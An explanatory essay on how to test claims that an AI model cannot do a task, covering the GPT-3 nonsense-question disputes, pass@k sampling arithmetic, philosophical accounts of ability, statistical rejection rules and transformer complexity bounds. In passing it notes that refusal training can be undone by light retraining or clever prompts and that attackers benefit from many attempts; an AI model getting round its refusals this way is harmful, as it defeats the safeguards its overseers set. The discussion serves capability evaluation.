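# How to test the claim that an AI model cannot perform a task

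## Why "the model cannot do this" is hard to test

An inability claim is a statement that an AI model cannot perform a task, such as adding two numbers or helping someone build a weapon. Critics make these claims to show where a technology falls short, and developers and regulators make them to argue that a system is safe because it cannot cause a particular harm. Watching a model fail at a task is not enough to show that it cannot do the task. Most of these disputes are about language models, which are AI systems that produce text. A language model can give different outputs to the same request, and very different ones to a slightly reworded request, so one person often gets the same model to do a task that it failed for someone else.

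A dispute over GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, illustrates the difficulty. That July, Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) reported the model's answers to a series of questions. GPT-3 correctly answered how many eyes a giraffe has and who was president of the United States in 1801. It also answered that the sun has one eye, and that you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to object to a nonsense question. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded by changing the text before the questions to describe a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples. GPT-3 then objected to nonsense questions.

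In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti tested the trick on a longer list of questions, with more examples in the opening text. GPT-3 objected to 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the sensible questions it got wrong were ones nobody could expect it to answer, such as a request for Larry Page's email password. The 29 includes "How does a computer hard drive work?", which GPT-3 rejected at first. Every example beginning with "How" had been nonsense, and GPT-3 accepted the question after Sabeti added two sensible ones. He also rewrote eight of his nonsense examples as sensible questions. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", but his totals don't count these rewrites.

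The argument resumed in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and a colleague published a new set of absurd exchanges with GPT-3. A forum post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, responded with another "yo be real" prompt and a single unedited run in which a newer version of GPT-3 distinguished sensible questions from nonsense. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that the model was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, so he asked it sensible but odd questions. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. Davis had reworded the prompt to allow "I don't know" as an answer, but when he reran some of his questions under the original wording, those that had received "yo be real"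 received it again. He concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was not reliable.

All of these transcripts are genuine. Everyone in the dispute accepted that GPT-3 had written them, but they disagreed on which outputs are evidence about what it can do.

### Where an output comes from

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, and GPT-3 has about 51,000 of them. Separate software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the output ends. The starting text, called the prompt, contains the question and anything the user adds to it, such as instructions or worked examples. A sample is one complete output drawn at random in this way.

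Sabeti printed some of the probabilities GPT-3 gave for the first token of its answer to "How many bonks are in a quoit?" under Cammarata's prompt. "Yo", which begins an objection to the question, got 35.91%, and "A" got 17.50%. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so GPT-3 objects every time. At one, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so roughly one run in six begins with "A", which Sabeti found leads to the statement that a quoit has two bonks. Whether GPT-3 recognises the question as nonsense at temperature one is therefore best reported as a percentage. The same randomness explains the four contradictory answers that *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022) reports from asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes.

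A test also needs a verifier to determine which outputs are successes. The verifier may be a human reader, an answer key or a program that checks the result, and the choice can change the score considerably. Sabeti asked GPT-3 six sensible questions about mostly impossible feats, such as whether a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox, to which GPT-3 answered yes. GPT-3 scored six out of six if success means treating the question as sensible, but only two if it means answering correctly.

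Once someone has fixed the prompt, the settings and the verifier, each sample has some chance of succeeding. Call this the success probability, p. The chance that k independent samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

for a single problem. Suppose p is 1%. One sample will almost certainly fail. A hundred samples will contain a success 63% of the time, and five hundred will contain one more than 99% of the time. A tester who stops after two samples reports that the model can't do the task, a tester who reads five hundred reports that it can, and they have tested the same model on the same prompt. (In practice nobody knows p beforehand, and estimating pass@k from data takes some care.)

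### One success against any number of failures

In its weakest sense, "the model can do this" means that at least one sample from at least one prompt succeeds. "The model cannot do this" then means that every sample from every prompt fails. A single success proves the first claim and refutes the second, but in practice no list of failures can prove the second, because some prompts always remain untried. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, so a tester could in principle try them all at temperature zero, but GPT-3's vocabulary allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens.

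The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Popper proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Claims that something exists somewhere fail this test: finding a white raven would prove that there is one, but no search, however long, could prove that there isn't. By this criterion, "the model cannot do this" is a more scientific claim than "some prompt would work", because a single success would refute it. No observation could refute "some prompt would work", so its defender can repeat it after any number of failures. Popper also warned that falsifiability depends on how people behave. Someone can protect any statement,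 including an inability claim, by redefining a term or disputing the observation whenever a counterexample appears.

### Taken literally, the claim is false before anyone tests it

In the standard design, a language model gives each possible next token a score z and makes the token's probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. So does every string of tokens, since its probability is a product of positive numbers. For any task that consists of writing the right text, p is therefore above zero, and pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. With enough attempts, the model will add the numbers correctly, or write out a proof of any theorem that has one.

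Eventual success refutes the inability claim, but we learn nothing about the model from it, because a machine that types letters at random would also succeed eventually. Success can also take a very long time. If the right answer has twenty tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a hundred, the probability p of producing it in one sample is 10^−40, and an even chance of one success takes about 7 × 10^39 samples.

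Some settings do make certain outputs impossible. Many interfaces truncate the sampling, keeping either a fixed number of the most likely tokens or just enough of them to make up, say, 95% of the probability. Every other token then has a probability of exactly zero, so a string that needs one of them cannot appear from that prompt. Length limits also rule out long answers. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran their tests with the default settings, which included a maximum length of 200, so GPT-3 could not complete any task that needed a longer answer. In these cases a literal inability claim can be true, but it is true because of a setting that the next user can change in a few seconds.

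A better use of the arithmetic is to ask how many samples a success takes. The essayist Gwern Branwen did this for poetry. With the smallest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, he typically read a few hundred samples to find a good poem. With the largest GPT-2 he read 50 to 100, and with GPT-3, once he had a good prompt, he read about five and sometimes three. All of these models can literally write a good poem, as can the random typing machine, but they differ in how many samples they need.

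### Taken loosely, the claim survives any result

People ordinarily use "cannot" in a weaker sense, to mean that the model can't do the task reliably, or without luck or a lot of help. They rarely specify how much luck or help is too much, so a critic can attribute a success to luck and a defender can blame a failure on the prompt.

Gwern (2020) summed up the defender's position on Twitter on 17 July, during the first nonsense dispute: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Edsger Dijkstra had made the same remark about software tests and bugs half a century earlier. Most of the times that GPT-3 had seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. In his longer essay on GPT-3, he noted that writing numbers with commas greatly improved its arithmetic, and that better prompts raised its score from below chance to above 70% on a benchmark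 about the meanings of words in context. He asked critics to try several prompts, check their settings and look at where the outputs went wrong before announcing that a model can't do something, which seems fair.

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, August 2020), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis anticipated the defence that a different prompt might have worked. They had given GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." They then showed that GPT-3 correctly answered that the mixture is safe when given a longer prompt, with a preamble about dangerous mixtures and two answers to choose from. They objected that you can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a good objection, because a tester who already knows the answer and rewords the question until it appears has supplied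 some of the knowledge, and a blind guess between two options is right half the time.

So the first half of Gwern's slogan is too strong. A success proves that the model has the knowledge only if luck and the tester's help are unlikely to explain it. The second half is nearly right, but sampling isn't the only way to test a model. Gwern himself looked at GPT-3's token probabilities on a parity problem, where the answer is always 0 or 1, and found that they stayed at almost exactly 50:50 no matter how many worked examples he added. That is decent evidence that GPT-3 couldn't solve the problem, at least with prompts of that form.

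The comments under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* contain examples of these excuses. One reader tried the post's prompt and found that GPT-3 output "yo be real" when asked who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. A defender reran the reader's questions with a setting that generates twenty outputs and keeps the most likely one. The answers were mostly better, so the defender blamed the earlier failures on bad sampling and concluded that GPT-3 had the capability. But the rerun also got the question of whether ten elephants fit in one Tesla wrong, which the reader's run had got right, and nobody took this as a sign that the capability was missing.

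Retesting only the failures biases the result in a similar way. The blogger Scott Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020, gave them to the 2022 version and got four correct answers. Davis and Marcus objected that this procedure can detect improvement but not decline. When they reran their whole set of examples, the success rate was 50%, up from 45% in 2020, but the newer version miscounted some frogs on a log that the older one had counted correctly.

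One comment in that thread goes a long way towards settling the nonsense dispute. The commenter pointed out that telling the model to expect nonsense makes the task much easier. He supposed, guessing at both figures, that GPT-3 starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability that a question is nonsense, and that the warning raises this to 1 in 3. To become 80% confident that a question is nonsense, a warned model would then need evidence 8 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one, while an unwarned model would need evidence about 40,000 times as likely. A crude cue, such as two words that seldom appear together, might be enough for the warned model but would fall far short for the unwarned one. Noticing nonsense without a warning is therefore a different task from sorting questions after one. Lacker was right that GPT-3 failed at the first task under his prompt, and Cammarata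 and Sabeti were right that it did fairly well at the second.

### "Three plus five equals"

The best-known example of an inability claim that went wrong comes from "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. The paper argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In an appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once produced a story without giving a number. They wrote that the problem was beyond the current capability of GPT-2 and, they would argue, of "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns from text alone.

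Those are two separate claims, and they turned out differently. The one about every pure language model was refuted within months. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports 100% accuracy on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition, from a model that had learned by predicting text and had no special training in arithmetic. One model was enough to refute the claim because it covered every pure language model and the answers were easy to check. If the claim is changed to say that GPT-3 gets its sums right without understanding them, it may be true, but it no longer rules out any answer a language model might print, so no test of those answers can count against it.

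The narrower claim, about GPT-2, is harder to judge. Five samples from one prompt are very little evidence. A model with a 20% chance of saying "eight" on each attempt would miss all five times about a third of the time. Four of GPT-2's five outputs put a number from five to ten straight after "equals", so it very likely had a real chance of saying "eight". But a sixth output that said "eight" would not have shown that GPT-2 could do the task, since a model choosing at random among those six numbers would say it one time in six.

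Later studies gave GPT-2 further training, a possibility that Bender and Koller didn't mention. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2, after training on arithmetic problems, got 53.35% of two-digit additions right, far more than guessing would, but almost none with four or five digits. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) reports that training GPT-2 Large, the version Bender and Koller used, to follow instructions raised its score on a set of school maths word problems from 1.5% to 15.0%. Whether these results refute the claim depends on whether a retrained GPT-2 still counts as GPT-2. The appendix doesn't specify that, or how many prompts and samples the model should get, and a claim has to specify such things before a result can refute it.

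## Wording the claim so that a result could refute it

Written out in full, an inability claim has five parts:

For every method in class E, within budget B, model version M succeeds on task distribution T with probability below p₀.

E is the set of permitted ways to get the model to do the task, such as prompts, tools, sampling settings or further training. B limits the samples, computation, money, time and human help that a method may use. M is one particular model. T covers the problems, how often each comes up, and the verifier that marks the answers. The claimant picks the threshold p₀, which applies to a method's whole run, not to one sample. If a method draws 100 samples and keeps any that passes a set of unit tests, the number to compare with p₀ is pass@100.

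One method in E that reaches p₀ within the budget is enough to refute the claim, so anyone defending it has to argue about every method in E, including the ones nobody has tried.

Bender and Koller's claim about GPT-2 named a model and, roughly, a task. A complete version might be that GPT-2 Large correctly completes fewer than half of all sums of two single-digit numbers written in words, given any prompt without worked examples and one sample at the default settings. This version is less interesting than the original, but a test run on a laptop could refute it.

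### The parts that people leave out

Whether a retrained GPT-2 is still GPT-2 is a matter of convention. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On that convention, further training makes a new model, whose success at two-digit addition doesn't refute a claim about the old one. They do count that success as indirect evidence about the old model if the retraining took very little computation compared with the original training. An evaluator worried that people will download and retrain a model can instead keep M fixed and add retraining to E. Either choice works, as long as the claim specifies it.

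Products cause more confusion than retraining does. A chatbot is a model plus hidden instructions, filters and sometimes tools, and its owner can change any of these without changing the name. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every output of some harmful kind. The product then can't produce that kind of output, but the model inside it still can, and anyone who gets the model without the filter can use it to do so.

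If the claim doesn't specify which inputs it covers, each side can pick its own examples. GPT-3 was perfect at two-digit addition but not at three-digit addition, so whether "GPT-3 can't add reliably" is true depends on how long the numbers are. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests always pairing a capability with a set of inputs on which the model has it. The choice of inputs can reverse the verdict. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an older language model that scored well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Other researchers found that three shortcuts largely explained its score, including accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples they wrote to make the shortcuts fail.

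Even with T fixed, an average can't distinguish a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest from one that solves every problem half the time. Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples succeed, can. The verifier belongs in T because a change of verifier can look like a change in the model. GPT-4 once seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates because it had started formatting its code slightly differently, which the success condition didn't allow for.

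A claim without E is too easy to refute. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model outputs 57, but this doesn't show that it can add. E therefore has to exclude prompts that contain the answer, and also less obvious help, such as a person who rewords the question until the right answer appears.

The budget matters for a similar reason. Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility*, imagines Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. If the safe has a million combinations and she tries a new one every five seconds, she gets through 120 in ten minutes, which gives her about a 0.01% chance of opening it, and through all of them in 58 days. It is fair to tell the owner that Maisy can't open the safe if the guard comes back in ten minutes, but not if the owner is leaving for the summer.

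### What "can" means

The threshold p₀ is the part people most often leave out, because the ordinary word "can" doesn't specify a number. Philosophers have long argued about what "can" means.

On a popular analysis, a person can do something if they do it in some possible situation consistent with the relevant facts about them and their surroundings. One success is then enough to show that they can, since whatever has happened is possible. Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s, in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, that abilities don't obey the same logical rules as possibilities. His best-known counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime. Kenny concluded that the player lacks the ability, since he couldn't do it again.

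In another of Kenny's examples, he picks cards from a pack without looking at the faces. He can pick a card that is either red or black whenever someone asks for one, but he can't pick a red card on request or a black card on request. If ability were just possibility, this would be a contradiction, because any situation in which he picks a card is one in which he picks a red card or a black one. Similarly, a model that guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions can always give one of the two answers, but it can't give the right one on request.

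Not everyone accepts the darts example. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the view that doing something shows you were able to do it. His example is Susie, a small child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. He thinks the chance that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm is obviously 0.1%, which makes sense only if a lucky hit counts as being able to hit it. His evidence is his own intuition and some informal polling. But he limits the argument to specific abilities, meaning abilities to do something at a particular time and place. He expects everyone to agree that one hit doesn't show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. Nearly all claims that AI models can't do something are about general abilities, so Mandelkern's argument doesn't support the idea that one success refutes them.

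An alternative is to require repeated success. On Romy Jaster's "success view", which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, someone can do something if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. This gives the right answer for the darts player, and also for a good golfer who misses an easy putt, since one failure barely changes the proportion. The view resembles the full form of the claim, with the relevant situations corresponding to T and "sufficiently high" to p₀, but someone still has to specify both.

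### Would the model succeed if it tried?

Jaster counts only the situations in which the person intends to succeed. That seems right, because a strong swimmer who stays on the beach isn't failing to swim. Similarly, when GPT-3 answered Lacker's question about how to sporgle a morgle, it may have been continuing a quiz in the expected style. If so, its answer is poor evidence about whether it could have recognized the question as nonsense.

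Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions under which it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The conditions include the prompt and the sampling settings. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the same definition. It comes from an analysis of human ability that goes back at least to David Hume.

A language model may not have intentions, so Harding and Sharadin define trying without them. A model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at that task. They suggest testing whether the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the tester replaces 23 with 24 and expects a different answer, then asks for "the sum of 23 and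 34" and expects 57 again. The model that was told to output 57 fails the first check because it gives 57 for every sum. Trying doesn't require success, so a model that always answers one too high passes both checks even though it gets every sum wrong.

An evaluator who follows this account collects answers to many questions under several sets of conditions, discards those that fail the test for trying, and measures the success rate among the rest. For example, GPT-2 continued "Three plus five equals" five times. One continuation was a story without a number, so the evaluator would discard it. The other four gave wrong numbers. To find out whether these were attempts at addition, the evaluator would ask for three plus fifty. If GPT-2 still produced small numbers, it was probably supplying a plausible word rather than adding.

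The account is most useful for refusals. Developers train chatbots on human ratings so that they decline harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this affects how often a model tries, but not what happens when it tries. They add that a small amount of further training can undo the effect and that cleverly written prompts get around it. The claim "This model cannot write hate speech" can therefore be false even if the model refuses every ordinary request for it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes a similar point about tendencies in general: a system that communicates well but seldom manipulates people is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, but not for lack of skill.

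The oldest objection to this kind of analysis is that some people can't try. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described someone with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say he is able to. Harding and Sharadin raise a similar case for models. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability.

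They reply by borrowing an amendment that Mandelkern and two colleagues made in 2017. A person has an ability if some action is practically available to them and trying that action would bring about the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the three don't explain what makes an action practically available. Harding and Sharadin's answer for language models is the probability that the model produces text that counts as the action. This works, but it brings back the probability that the talk of trying was supposed to replace. To find out whether hate speech is available to the model, an evaluator has to estimate how likely the model is to produce it under each prompt in E.

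The test is also hard to apply to some tasks, such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters, so there is nothing irrelevant to change. Sampling at a temperature of one is random, so a model that gets a sum right 60% of the time will often change its answer when the tester has changed nothing, and a strict tester would discard good attempts. Comparing the whole spread of answers before and after the change would fix this, but it takes many more samples.

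A more serious problem is that incompetence can look like not trying. Suppose a model consistently gets one sum in ten right and produces nearly random numbers for the others. The random answers change with every rewording, so the tester discards them as non-attempts, and the model has a perfect record on what is left. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this. They say the assessment of reliability should depend on how many outputs the tester has discarded, and they advise against drawing conclusions about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. For an inability claim, it seems safer to count every output as an attempt unless there is a positive sign that it wasn't, such as a refusal, and to report the success rate both with and without the discarded outputs.

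### Three successes in a thousand samples

Suppose a model attempts one hard problem 1,000 times with the same prompt and succeeds three times. Its estimated success probability is 0.3% per try. At that rate, the chance of at least one success (pass@k) is 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3%, in ten tries and 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%, in 1,000 tries. Whether the model "cannot" solve the problem therefore depends on how many tries the claim allows.

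| Claim about this model, prompt and problem | Estimate | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|
| No sample will ever succeed | 3 samples did | No |
| A single sample succeeds less than half the time | 0.3% | Yes |
| A user with 10 tries succeeds less than 10% of the time | 3% | Yes |
| A user with 1,000 tries succeeds less than 10% of the time | 95% | No |
| The model succeeds less than half the time when it tries | Depends on the other 997 samples | Unknown |

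Three successes give only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%. Across that range, the chance of at least one success is between about 0.6% and 8% for a user with ten tries, and between about 46% and nearly 100% for a user with 1,000 tries, so none of the verdicts changes.

The meaning of the last row depends on what the failures were. If all 997 were real attempts at the problem, the model fails nearly every time it tries. If 995 were refusals, it made five attempts and succeeded in three, so the claim looks doubtful, although five attempts are very few.

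The 95% figure also holds only if the user can recognise a correct answer. A user with 1,000 candidate proofs can find the correct ones with a proof-checking program, but a user with 1,000 pieces of medical advice and no way to check them has to pick one, and if they pick blindly their chance is back to 0.3%. The budget in a claim about what a user could achieve with many tries should therefore include the resources needed for checking.

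These claims apply only to this one problem. To claim that the model can't solve problems of this kind, the evaluator would need to test it on a sample of them and average the results.

### A low threshold for misuse and a high one for usefulness

Harding and Sharadin remark that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if a model succeeds in any situation. But a company that wants a model to do its accounts might find one mistake in a hundred too many. Both uses of "can" are reasonable, though they set very different thresholds for how reliably the model must succeed.

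The difference comes from who has to deal with the failures. An attacker who can check results easily can discard 999 bad attempts and use the good one. Attackers also benefit from making many attempts, since a million attempts with a 0.3% chance of success produce about 3,000 successes. The accountant can't simply discard the bad results, because finding the mistakes means doing the accounts again.

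So "the model can't do this" is a weak claim when the threshold is 99% and a very strong one when the threshold is 0.01%. A couple of failures in a row are decent evidence for the weak claim. For the strong one they are worth almost nothing, since a model with a success probability of 1%, a hundred times the threshold, would also fail twice in a row 98% of the time. A success rate of 90% supports the critic who says that nobody can rely on the model and also the regulator who says that it could help an attacker. Trouble starts when someone takes evidence for the critic's claim and uses it to reassure the regulator. (How low the threshold should be in a safety decision depends on how bad the harm is.)

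### When does a result refute a probability?

No result can strictly contradict a claim that contains a probability. Suppose the claim is that a single sample succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, and 50 samples out of 1,000 succeed. A model with a success probability of 0.05% could still produce that result through extreme luck. Popper conceded in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that probability statements are "impervious to strict falsification". This looked like a serious problem for his view that scientific statements must be falsifiable, since many of them are probabilistic.

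Popper answered that scientists have to agree to treat results that are improbable enough as if the hypothesis had ruled them out. He also asked where such high improbability begins, and no calculation can answer that.

The philosopher Donald Gillies tried to turn this decision into an exact rule. The obvious rule, which goes back to the eighteenth century, is to reject a hypothesis when the observed result is improbable under it. That rule would reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair after any 20 tosses, because each particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million. Counting heads instead of using the exact sequence helps, but not enough, because the chance of exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is only 2.5%. A rule that rejects a hypothesis when the result has a probability below 5% would therefore reject the hypothesis that the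 coin is fair even if exactly half the tosses were heads.

*A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* (Gillies, 1971) therefore adds a further condition. The results that count against the hypothesis must be improbable taken together, and each must also be much less probable than the most likely result. For the 1,000 tosses, these are counts far from 500. A tester might reject the hypothesis of a fair coin after fewer than 469 heads or more than 531, which a fair coin produces a little under 5% of the time. Statisticians who follow Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson instead choose the results that would be most likely if the hypothesis were false. Gillies criticised their theory, but the choice between the two approaches makes little practical difference for inability claims. The alternative to a low success probability is a higher one, so both approaches reject the claim when there are too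 many successes.

Suppose the claim about the model with three successes in 1,000 samples is that p, the success probability of one sample, is below 0.1%. If p were exactly 0.1%, the chance of three or more successes would be 8%, and the chance of four or more would be 1.9%. A tester who wants to reject a true claim at most 5% of the time must therefore require at least four successes to refute it. Three successes don't refute the claim, even though the estimate of 0.3% is three times the threshold. They do refute the claim that p is below 0.01%, because the chance of two or more successes would be less than 0.5% if p were 0.01%.

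The tester has to set and register the limit before sampling. Otherwise, someone who has already seen three successes can decide whether 8% is small enough based on which answer they prefer.

A test that fails to refute the claim may give it little support. If p, the chance of success per sample, were 0.01%, 1,000 samples would contain no success about 90% of the time, so finding none is very weak evidence that p is below 0.01%. Refuting the claim for one prompt also refutes it for any E that contains that prompt, provided the budget allows that many samples. If the claim is not refuted for that prompt, the rest of E is still untested.

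### What a proof can settle before any sampling

A few inability claims need no rejection rule because they are provable. The simplest are about missing inputs. A text-only model cannot take in audio, so it cannot tell a sincere "that's great" from a sarcastic one if both reach it as the same two words.

Suppose the two tones are equally common and the model answers "sarcastic" with probability q. The text is identical for both recordings, so q is too. The chance of a correct answer is therefore ½q + ½(1 − q), which is one half for any q. If the model must give one answer, no prompt, further training or extra sampling can improve on that. But this proof assumes that no other part of the system processes the recording. If E allows a transcription program that adds "(sarcastically)" to the text, the claim is false.

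The same goes for missing outputs. A model that only produces text can't open a door unless its text goes to a program that controls the lock. Length limits can also prove that a model can't do a task, since it can't use a document that exceeds its maximum input length unless E allows someone to feed it the document in pieces.

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input makes each layer wider but adds no layers, so the number of steps that must happen one after another stays the same. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this in a 2023 theorem, which assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the model stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision for an input of length n. Under those assumptions, a circuit in the class TC⁰ can compute anything that the model computes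 in one pass. TC⁰ circuits are built from AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates, and their depth doesn't grow with the input, while their size grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to bound how accurate a model can be. One of their tasks resembles following five cups as someone rearranges them. The input is a list of rearrangements, all from a set of 60 called the group A₅, and the answer is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole list. Random guessing is right one time in 60. He and colleagues take from Miles and Viola (2013) the result that, for long enough lists, no circuit of this kind does noticeably better than guessing, so no transformer that has to answer in one pass does either. Training can't help, because the bound holds for every setting of the parameters.

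This inability claim covers even models that nobody has built yet, but it has two limits. At the precision that Merrill and Sabharwal assumed, it depends on a conjecture that most experts believe but nobody has proved, that TC⁰ circuits are strictly weaker than NC¹ circuits, whose depth can grow slowly with the input. It also applies only to lists that are "long enough", without specifying how long that is for a particular model, so nobody can tell from the theorem alone whether a given model will fail on a list of 20. He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Without intermediate steps, the models did well on short lists but collapsed on longer ones, and models with more layers could handle longer lists before collapsing.

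The bound also applies only to the accuracy of a single final answer, not to pass@k. If a model guesses at random among the 60 possibilities, 1,000 samples will almost certainly include the right one, and a user with a checker could pick it out.

The most important condition is that the model must answer at once, without writing intermediate steps. When a model writes out its steps (a chain of thought), each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that writes T tokens gets T sequential passes, so the limit on sequential steps disappears if T can grow with the problem. In the cups task, the model can write down the arrangement after each move and needs only one easy step at a time. Small transformers trained to do this by He and colleagues solved the task at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps before the final answer.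 Filler text can't replace the steps, because the limit applies again when the written tokens don't depend on the intermediate results.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how far this goes in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, which includes the cups. If it grows as a polynomial, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. (The last two results need a slight change to the standard design.)

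These positive results show only that some setting of the parameters would perform the task. Training may never have found that setting for a particular model, so the results don't refute the claim that M can't perform the task. A limit that holds for all transformers does prove such a claim.

Even so, the positive results leave little hope of proving that current models can't do something. Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they depend on them. In experiments by He and colleagues, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems. A proof that assumes an immediate answer therefore applies to a way of using these models that hardly anyone would choose for a hard problem. To find out what the models can't do with their chains intact,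 an evaluator has to sample their answers and grade them.

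## Deciding what counts as success and what guessing would achieve

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which may make a true inability claim look false, or reject a right answer, which may make a false claim look true. These errors matter more here than in an ordinary exam because the successes are often rare. A marker who accepts one wrong answer in a thousand hardly changes the grade of a student who gets half the answers right. But if a model gets only one answer in ten thousand right, the same error rate produces about ten false successes for every real one.

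### Wrong answers that pass

If the model never gives a right answer and the verifier accepts each wrong answer independently with probability f, the chance of at least one false success in k samples is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If f is 0.1% and k is 1,000, that chance is 63%. A tester who treats one accepted answer as a refutation would then reject a true claim of inability more often than not, and almost certainly with 10,000 samples.

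Further sampling can't separate the real successes from the false ones. If the success probability is p, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

and k doesn't appear in it. With p at 0.01% and f at 0.1%, about 9% of the accepted answers are right, however many there are. Reading them does help, and it's cheap when successes are rare. A tester who finds three accepted answers in 1,000 samples has only three to read.

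In practice f depends on the model. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on particular inputs and check the results. The researchers drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. They then ran the programs that passed the original tests on extended versions, written earlier by others, with many more tests. In one task the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

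The weaker a model was on a single try, the more often its programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. For several models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. These models can't match that accuracy by resampling until a program passes, however many attempts they get.

False successes also became more common as the number of tries grew, even though each sample is independent of the last. Easy tasks get a passing program within a few tries, and on the tasks that remain, a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a false success as a loss of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was assumed to be free. With a high enough loss, it was best not to try at all. When the loss was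 small, the best number was much higher for some models, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

These results refute the claim that enough retries can make up for a weak model when ordinary unit tests are the verifier. They don't apply to tasks with a proof checker, where f is practically zero. They also suggest that anyone testing an inability claim should use one verifier to choose among the samples and a stricter one to grade the choice. Using the original tests for both would have hidden the false successes.

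### Right answers by luck

A perfect answer key doesn't prevent lucky guesses. The simplest chance baseline assumes that a problem has m equally likely answers, so k independent guesses include the right one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

| Possible answers | 1 guess | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, as in a multiple-choice test | 25% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 97% | nearly 100% |
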